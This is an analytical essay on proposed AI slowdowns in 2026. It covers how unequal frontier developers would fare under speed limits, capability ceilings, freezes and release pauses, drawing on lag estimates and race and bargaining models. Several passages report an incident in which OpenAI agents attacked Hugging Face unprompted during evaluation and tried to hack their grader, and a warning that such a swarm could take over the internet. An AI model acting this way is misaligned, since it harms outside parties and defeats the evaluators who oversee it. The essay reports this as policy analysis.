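# What an AI slowdown should restrict when competitors are unequal

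## The competitors, their positions and the call to slow down

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, short of a permanent stop. People in the industry usually call it pacing. The proposals concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all said publicly that the frontier should advance more slowly. By early December they had not agreed on what to limit. Agreement is hard partly because the developers are unequal, so the same limit may set back a company that is behind much more than one that is ahead, or the reverse.

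### How a frontier model comes about

A developer produces each new generation of models in a training cycle that runs from pretraining through reinforcement learning to testing. It then deploys the model, usually inside the company first. A limit could apply at any of these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Limits that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection | A later start; a cap on computing power |
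| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, such as writing code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever scored well | A later start; a cap on computing power |
| Testing | The developer, sometimes with outside assessors, measures what the model can do and how it behaves | A capability ceiling: a measured level that developers agree not to pass until they meet a safety condition |
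| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the model, among other things to build the next one | A waiting period before such use; a cap on computing power for AI research |
| Release | Customers or the public get access | A delay; a test that the model must pass first |

The order is less strict in practice than in the table, since a developer can use a model internally for months before deciding whether to release it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to cover several of these points. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he proposes that companies assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release.

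UA.News also describes pretraining as the most expensive stage, which was true for years but may no longer be. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. In the same estimate, the share of post-training, which is mostly reinforcement learning, rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. If the estimate is roughly right, a cap on pretraining compute alone would leave most training compute unrestricted. Delaying the start of pretraining could still hold back the later stages, because they need a pretrained model to work on.

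### Who is in the race

The leading American developers are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying on 30 November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In what follows, a leader is a developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer whose best model matches what the leader had some months earlier.

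The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning the company publishes the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) and anyone can download and run them. Their rankings change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third worldwide in July on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth.

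The gap looked larger still in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, 65 points on the same index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the weeks before, which accounts for part of the gap. But Tom's Hardware also names two real causes. Tighter US rules on renting out data-centre chips have reportedly delayed releases from Zhipu AI, which makes Z.ai's GLM models, and American companies have made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs, a practice known as distillation.

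### Measuring the distance

The capability gap between two developers is the distance between their best models, measured in months of progress at the normal rate. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower eight points behind therefore has a capability gap of about seven months.

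Calendar lead is the time the follower needs, at its current speed, to reach the leader's present level. If the follower also gains 14 points a year, it needs seven months to gain the eight points it lacks, and the two measures match. They differ when speeds change. If both developers slow to seven points a year, the capability gap is still seven months of normal progress, but the follower now needs almost fourteen months to reach the leader's present level. If only the leader slows down, the gap shrinks each month.

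Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. For open-weight models from any country, it found a shorter average lag of four months since January 2026, and an average difference of eight points. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because at 14 points a year, eight points amount to nearly seven months.

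The timing of model releases probably explains some of this. Developers release models weeks or months apart, and a follower's model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier leading one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag: match the follower's model to the next leading model above it, match it to the next one below, or fit smooth lines to both series and compare those. In an invented example, a leader releases a model scoring 146 in January and one scoring 150 in June, and a follower reaches 148 in December. Matching upwards gives a lag of six months and matching downwards gives eleven, while a straight line between the leader's two models gives about eight and a half. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which at least do not depend on a single release date.

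Other estimates use different tests. NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that, on cyber capabilities alone, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware wrongly treats that result as a general gap and suggests that the overall lag could grow to nine months.

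*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a much smaller figure from Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who put the best Chinese models just 3 per cent behind their American rivals in October, down from about 9 per cent in May. They relied on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But when the top models have similar scores, a small difference can represent many months of work, so the estimates in months are the better guide to how long a leader could safely wait.

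Even these share a weakness. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that Epoch dates models by public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so release dates understate the American lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead by doing so. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate to allow for such delays. The size of that correction is one analyst's judgement, since outsiders cannot date a model they have never seen, but it is hard to dispute that the lead is longer than release dates suggest.

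The gap would also be wider if followers had to work alone. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank whose figure ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times the computing power of the top Chinese ones, which would give them a lead of about 13 months if past trends held. Distillation closes about half of that lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national advantage in computing power lower, at nine to one, but considers it America's real advantage, more so than a few months' head start in research.

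### How slowing down became a live proposal

Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no company or country would dare to slow down alone. Shengjia Zhao, one of the signatories, added that the idea works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

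In the same month, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack harmed nobody and did minimal economic damage. It happened while the agents were being evaluated, and customers were not using them.

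Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August there was still no formal agreement to slow down. The White House wanted to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was the Hugging Face incident. He warned that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked machines. The second was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Public data do not clearly show this acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the scores of the most capable models have risen in a straight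 line since late 2024, although an acceleration inside the companies would show up in an index of released models only after a delay.

Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not halt training. Companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, a permanent place inside it. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
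2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes how Amodei ranked the options within the third step by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a general slowdown or pause the hardest.

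According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve that the frontier needs pacing, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Critics objected to the call to slow down for different reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, was among those who argued that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, and he challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. President Trump also did not want to risk the US lead over China. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, feared rules written by a handful of powerful companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects that the plan is too weak.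 He thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, so the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard for a deal with China.

Much of this dispute depends on the lag estimates. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because after that Chinese projects would pull ahead. He also hopes for an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability, but a lead that rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months may not be long enough. Democracies could slow down for longer if Chinese developers depend on American advances and would slow down with them, as ChinaTalk argues. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any pacing how much would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

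On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Their differences became plainer on 30 November, when several of them spoke again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a stop or pause and outlined a five-part law that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reprints a 2 December Axios article that lists the other positions. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation. Congress had passed no new law by then.

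Supporters of a slowdown have not all endorsed the same limit, and some have endorsed no particular limit. Musk's three-word statement in September does not commit him to any rule. Altman said then that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has costs. He was describing a side effect of caution more than a limit on speed. The proposals of 30 November are more specific and differ more from each other. Amodei would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. This would limit how quickly one generation follows another but set no upper bound on any generation. Altman and Brockman would set an upper bound but would not limit the speed of progress below it.

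## Why leaders and followers want different slowdowns

The speed limit that Amodei proposed on 30 November would preserve the distance between two developers if both slowed down equally. The upper bound that Altman and Brockman proposed would let the developer behind catch up, because both would have to stop at the same level.

### A six-month lead under different limits

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and both normally progress at the same rate. If both slow to half speed, the capability gap stays at six months of normal progress, but the follower needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's current level. During that year, only the leader can sell models at that level or use them in its own research.

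Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader. Under a full freeze, the follower never catches up. Under a common ceiling set three months of progress above the leader's current level, the leader stops in month 3 and the follower, continuing at normal speed, reaches the ceiling in month 9. If only the leader slows to half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month each month and closes in twelve months.

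| Terms | Follower reaches the leader's present level | Follower draws level with the leader | Gap after 12 months | Who gains, compared with no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 6 | Never | 6 months | – |
| Both at half speed | Month 12 | Never | 6 months | Leader |
| Both freeze | Never | Never | 6 months | Leader |
| Common ceiling three months above the leader | Month 6 | Month 9 | None | Follower |
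| Only the leader at half speed | Month 6 | Month 12 | None | Follower |

The last column is based only on each developer's position relative to the other. On that measure, the leader prefers equal rates or a freeze. A follower that wants parity prefers the ceiling, which lets it catch up three months sooner than if only the leader slowed down. But a follower that hopes to take the lead prefers a slowdown by the leader alone, because then nothing stops the follower from overtaking the leader.

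The effect on the lead also depends on the size of the slowdown. If both developers work at a fraction *f* of normal speed, a gap of *g* months becomes a calendar lead of *g*/*f* months. If only the leader slows to that speed, it loses its lead after *g*/(1 − *f*) months. At 90 per cent of normal speed, a shared slowdown would extend a six-month lead to only 6.7 months, and a leader slowing down alone would keep some lead for five years. The effect of a ceiling depends on how long it lasts. If the developers lift it in month 2, the leader has lost nothing, and if they lift it in month 6, the leader has lost three of its six months.

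Two common objections to a slowdown contradict each other unless they are about different kinds of slowdown. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, smaller companies complain that a slowdown would make the leaders' advantage permanent, while President Trump is sure that only China would be happy about it. The smaller companies have in mind a freeze, or a slowdown in which every developer advances at the same rate. Trump's objection makes sense only if American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not.

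The arithmetic so far assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader. In practice, followers also advance by drafting, which means using the leader's outputs, methods and proven choices. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries. The follower's speed is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed from its own research, *G* is the gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows, there is less to learn, so the follower slows down. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

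Gan took the inputs from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch a halted leader. That implies that about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. These inputs are judgements, not measurements, but they change the table considerably. The follower would reach the common ceiling in month 15 instead of month 9. If the leader alone slowed to half speed, the gap would still be three months after a year and would eventually settle at a little over two months. The leader stays ahead as long as its speed is at least *a*, the pace the follower could manage alone.

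Equal cuts in research would not produce equal rates of progress either. If both sides halved their own research, the follower would still learn from the leader, and by the same formula the gap would shrink towards three months. A leader that wants to preserve the gap therefore has to consider what a limit applies to, even when the percentage is the same for everyone.

How much a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends on the kind of follower it has. In Gan's full calibration, in which computing power doubles every six months, a follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up within 6 months of a halt. If that follower also has the leader's computing power, it catches up in only 4.4 months.

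### Race models

Developers care about avoiding accidents as well as about their relative position, since an accident could harm both the leader and the follower. Game theorists have studied this trade-off since at least 2013, when *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

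A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its choice alone. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the top team leads the second by *Δ*. If the top team chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader's safety in equilibrium is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1), raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the leader's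 safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

This supports the leader's claim that it can be careful only because it is ahead, and it counts against limits that use up the lead without easing the rivalry. But the teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements, so the model does not include a ceiling that binds both sides. Such a ceiling would remove the follower's reason to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. Teams that know they are nearly level take the greatest risks.

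*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different view of information because its two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

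If the risk is low, the firms race and cannot sustain a joint slowdown. In a middle range of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above that range, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader waits for it, either immediately or after racing a little further, and once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety does. For unequal firms, this looks much more like a common ceiling than like equal rates. But if safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race forever and keep its lead.

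In one numerical example, a leader with a small lead slows to the pace of safety progress while its rival catches up. If the rival then joins the slowdown, the leader earns more than it would have by racing from the start. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing from the start. The difference is small, but it is enough for a leader to refuse to slow down. The leader's decision therefore depends more on what the rival will do after catching up than on what it does before then.

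Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models internally for a fixed time before releasing them. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. Secrecy is therefore the danger in their model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that openness is dangerous. The results differ because teams in the older model cannot respond to a breach, so they use what they learn about rivals only to judge how hard they must race. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide for an actual agreement.

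*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies two states that either pause or race at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, both pause. If they fear a rival's victory more, both race. In between, each would pause if it could trust the other to pause too. In a lopsided case the paper calls Subversion, the frontrunner fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, so it pauses, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

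In their model, the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. This is a problem for a common ceiling, which is designed to bring them level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms start to cooperate at that point, because each can see the other break away and race in return. A ceiling therefore most needs good monitoring when the follower reaches it.

Falling behind can itself make development less safe, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In the simplest version of the paper's game, each player either always or never takes precautions. When the maximum risk that skipping precautions ruins a player is below about 52 per cent, the only equilibrium is one in which no player takes them. That remains a possible equilibrium until the maximum risk reaches about 92 per cent.

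### Agreeing on terms and enforcing them

Competitors that would both gain from slowing down may still disagree about how to do it. Suppose a leader and a follower each insist on either equal rates or a common ceiling. If they insist on the same terms, they reach a deal. Otherwise, they keep racing. The payoffs below are invented, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower insists on equal rates | Follower insists on a common ceiling |
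|---|---|---|
| Leader insists on equal rates | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader insists on a common ceiling | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Either deal is better for both sides than no deal, and once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching alone. But the leader wants equal rates and the follower wants the ceiling, so each has a reason to hold out for the deal it prefers.

Now suppose the follower gets 2 without a deal. It would reject equal rates, which give it only 1, leaving only the ceiling. The leader still accepts the ceiling, since 1 is better than the 0 it gets without a deal. If the two could also agree on something in between, such as a speed limit with a higher ceiling, the follower would have to get more than 2 and the leader would get less than 2. If the leader's payoff without a deal also rose to 2, it would reject the ceiling, and neither of the original deals would be acceptable to both.

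A follower's position without a deal improves if drafting is easy, if its own computing power is growing quickly, or if it expects the leader to slow down anyway. The last of these is a problem for a cautious leader, because promising to slow down whatever others do offers the follower the bottom row of the first table without asking for anything in return. Amodei's immediate commitment in September was to admit embedded evaluators, which does not in itself require slowing down.

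The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of conflict in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He argued that governments first have to agree on one of several possible deals and then have to keep each other from cheating on it. Scholars had tended to classify each issue as either a bargaining problem or an enforcement problem. Fearon also warned that a two-by-two game greatly simplifies bargaining, which takes time and involves offers, bluffs and waiting.

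In his own model, two states hold out until one of them concedes the better deal. Waiting is costly, and the state that loses less from having no deal is the more powerful one. Once they agree, they enter a repeated game in which each could gain in the short run by cheating. A deal holds for a given state if

*r* × *T* ≤ ln((*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)),

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future, *T* is the time before the other side notices and responds to cheating, *a* is the gain from cheating, *c* is the cost of having no cooperation, and *z* is what the deal is worth to that state. Both states have to pass this test.

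Under the formula, cheating must be detected sooner when a deal is unequal. Suppose each side would gain 1.2 by cheating and lose 0.2 without cooperation. An even split, worth 0.5 to each side, can tolerate a detection delay almost 1.8 times as long as a split of 0.75 and 0.25 can, because the side getting 0.25 has so little to lose if the deal collapses. A follower that reluctantly accepted equal rates would therefore need closer monitoring than one that got a ceiling it liked.

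In Fearon's model, parties that care more about the future are less likely to cheat on a deal, but they also bargain harder over it, because a better deal is worth more to them if it lasts. Halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the expected delay before they agree. If competitors think a slowdown will shape the industry for a decade, they have good reason to argue over its terms for a long time.

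If the parties instead expect that nobody could enforce any deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously and can agree to anything. That may help explain why general support for a slowdown came within hours in September, while specific terms took months.

Gan adds that enforcement gets harder as a freeze goes on, because the leader has less time to notice and respond if a follower secretly resumes work. Developers keep installing computing power during the freeze, even though they aren't using it to advance. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower would close it in 12 months if it resumed work at the start of the freeze, in 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and in 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

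In Gan's game, with a fixed cost of monitoring, a voluntary freeze is sustainable until about month 19. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control in an open race instead of half, the freeze is sustainable only until about month 11, because the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the size of the change from such a small advantage suggests that inequality can shorten an agreement considerably.

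### The lock-in objection

The strongest objections to a slowdown come from companies that are behind. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed developer of open-source AI tools, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever has the strongest model today. He puts his institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the same gap as in the example above. Nick Frosst, co-founder of Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown under a private arrangement would favour the few companies with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was suspicious of any company that asks for regulation to protect its own position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies shut out of a market end up selling to an incumbent or closing.

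The leaders first answer that they are not proposing a freeze. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei wants to slow AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and Altman expects progress to remain rapid. Their answer is accurate but leaves out the effect on followers. At half speed, Bellamy's institute would need a year instead of six months to offer what the leaders have now, and would have to find the money to survive that year.

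It is also unclear how much followers would lose from a slowdown. If everyone continued at the same speed, followers would not catch up without a slowdown either, and the advantages that Frosst lists already exist. The objection is strongest for followers that expect to grow faster than the leaders or hope for a breakthrough, because a limit on everyone's speed would remove their chance to catch up. The lost time would still hurt other followers, but the slowdown would not cause the lasting gap.

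A harsher reply is that fewer competitors may be safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams increase the danger in most versions of their model, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry shifts its resources towards speed when it splits into more firms. But smaller companies fear consolidation, and the models count only accidents, leaving out higher prices and the political power of a few large firms.

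It is better to let followers continue while the leaders wait. A common ceiling does this, as does any rule that applies only above a certain level of capability. Neither would satisfy Cohere completely, because Gomez, its chief executive, objects to a few powerful companies writing the rules. AP reports that he also rejected Amodei's idea of exempting such companies from competition law. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he still considers the risks real and wants the world to confront them together, with solutions from the public and governments in consultation with industry.

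These statements match half of what we would expect from the example. Followers oppose a freeze and equal rates, but none of the three companies asked for a common ceiling instead. They may think a ceiling is unrealistic, or they may be better off with no deal.

### Meta's resistance and Anthropic's condition

Meta rejected coordination. On 15 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that each company should slow down when safety requires it and need not wait for an agreement. His example was Meta's Muse model, which had been held back for several months for work on safety and security. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reports that he thinks competition and the threat of lawsuits push developers towards safer systems, because people will not use agents that fail to do what they ask. He repeated this position eleven days later, according to Reuters'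 *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

This argument works for faults that customers notice and can sue over. It is weaker for the kind of accident Fudenberg and Koh consider, which harms every firm at once. It is also weaker for agents that cause trouble in testing, before any customer has used them, as OpenAI's did in July.

Zuckerberg's position also suited Meta. If each company decides for itself, the most cautious leaders slow down and everyone behind them gains. Meta was probably still behind at the time, since *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) was not published until 13 October. But self-interest does not explain everything, because Meta had delayed its own model without asking anyone else to do the same.

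Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, also reports that Meta committed to spending most of its computing power on products for people rather than on racing towards recursive self-improvement, and that Zuckerberg invited others to do the same. This promise is presumably easy for Meta to keep because its consumer business is enormous. A competitor that relies on AI to speed up its own research would give up more by making it.

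In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader gains from a temporary slowdown when the risk is high enough, even if its rival never joins. Forlini's view that coordinated efforts are doomed if one party does not comply therefore holds in the model only when the risk is low. Zuckerberg is the obvious candidate to refuse, but whether Meta's refusal would doom a slowdown depends on how dangerous the leaders believe the next models to be.

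Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 makes pausing conditional on a significant lead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this condition, since a developer with a large lead can take precautions that one in a close race cannot risk. But a follower has no lead, so if every developer adopted the same condition, only the leader would pause, and it would have to resume as its rivals approached. In the example, a leader could stop completely for six months at most, or about twelve on Gan's assumptions. A common ceiling would use up the lead that the policy requires, so a company with such a policy has good reason to prefer a limit on speed.

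The proposals of 30 November fit this pattern. Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring public model in late November, asked for speed limits. OpenAI, whose best public model scored somewhat lower, asked for limits on how capable AI may become. But two companies are not much evidence, and nobody outside them knows which has the stronger unreleased model.

### When the preferences reverse

A leader that expects a follower to overtake it would much prefer a common ceiling to equal rates, because as long as the ceiling holds, the worst that can happen is parity. A leader is most likely to fear being overtaken by a follower with a fast-growing supply of chips and strong research of its own. A freeze would suit the leader even better, but the follower would be harder to persuade.

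The same fear makes leaders wary of slowing down on their own. In Gan's calibration, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if leader and follower both race at full speed. The scenario is deliberately pessimistic, so the comparisons are more useful than the absolute numbers. A cap on monthly risk that binds only the leader raises the probability to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late, when models are already very capable, and the uncapped follower catches up.

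A twelve-month pause early on has the opposite effect. If the leader pauses alone and uses the time for safety research, the probability falls to 29 per cent, and if both pause, it falls to 27 per cent. These results assume that the danger ends for everyone once one side safely completes the most advanced AI. If they are even roughly right, the follower has little reason to join the pause, because it gets nearly all the safety benefit of a joint pause without slowing down.

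A follower also has reasons to accept less than parity. If the leader loses control of a model, the follower may be harmed too, yet it has no say in how careful the leader is. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, even though Hugging Face was not racing OpenAI. A follower that takes this risk seriously will value the race less than it would from its market prospects alone. In the bargaining game, a follower that could get 2 without a deal turned down equal rates. If it subtracts 2 for the risk of an accident, its payoff without a deal falls back to 0, and equal rates, which give it 1, become acceptable again.

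## Holding back releases

In a release pause, a developer withholds a finished model from customers and the public until a set date or until the model meets some condition. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, without an agreement between them.

During a release pause, only the developer and any partners it lets in can use the new model. Customers cannot misuse it, rivals cannot train on its answers, and the developer earns little or nothing from it. Older models normally stay on sale. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that customers could still use all of Anthropic's existing models when it disclosed a release pause in November.

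A developer that holds back a finished model can still train the next one, and its staff can use the finished model, including for AI research. It could hold back every new model for a year and still end the year with far more capable AI than it had at the start.

A release pause protects better against dangerous customers than against a model that its developer cannot control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so withholding the agents from customers would not have prevented the attack.

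### Whether a release pause is a slowdown

ChinaTalk does not count longer release delays as pacing, because capabilities go on growing at the same rate. The argument has three premises:

1. Slowing down means improving the capabilities of AI models less quickly, which is how Amodei put it in September.
2. Capabilities improve through research and training and, increasingly, through the use of existing models in that research.
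3. A release pause restricts none of these activities.

The first premise is Amodei's definition, and it suits his purpose. His two reasons for slowing down were agents that misbehaved in testing and AI that speeds up AI research, and both happen inside companies. Someone who worries mainly about criminals using AI could reject the definition, because they care about the most capable model that the public can use, and a release pause holds that back.

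There is some evidence for the second premise. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's research sped up in the same year that it kept one of its strongest models from the public for four months, so the delay may have reduced the speed-up but did not stop it.

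Critics can attack the argument's third premise because a release pause may take away money and feedback that research needs, even though it does not restrict research directly. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue.

How much the lost revenue matters depends on the developer. Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the nine months to 30 September, or about $3.7 billion a month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Its share offering in November was worth about $81 billion, almost 22 months of revenue at that rate. A company with such reserves does not have to cut research because one model comes out four months late, especially while it still sells its other models. It might even do more research if its researchers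 get the computing power that customers of the new model would have used. A smaller company with one good model and little cash might have to cut research.

Customers also notice faults that a developer's own tests miss. Tech Trenches reports that an AI director at the chipmaker AMD reviewed 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of Claude's visible thinking had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. Such feedback helps improve a product, but it is less clear that research depends on it, because a developer's own staff are demanding users too. Anthropic, for example, said in June that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its systems.

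If a rich leading company pauses releases for a few months, that hardly slows AI down. A pause of a year or more might slow it, and so might a much shorter pause by a company that uses sales of its last model to pay for the next.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI held back

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best-documented case. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 21 October 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held the model back for four months for safety. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February. The model's protections against use in cyberattacks were not ready, so until June the company gave access only to a few partners for defensive work. Amodei argues that many companies used those months to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities.

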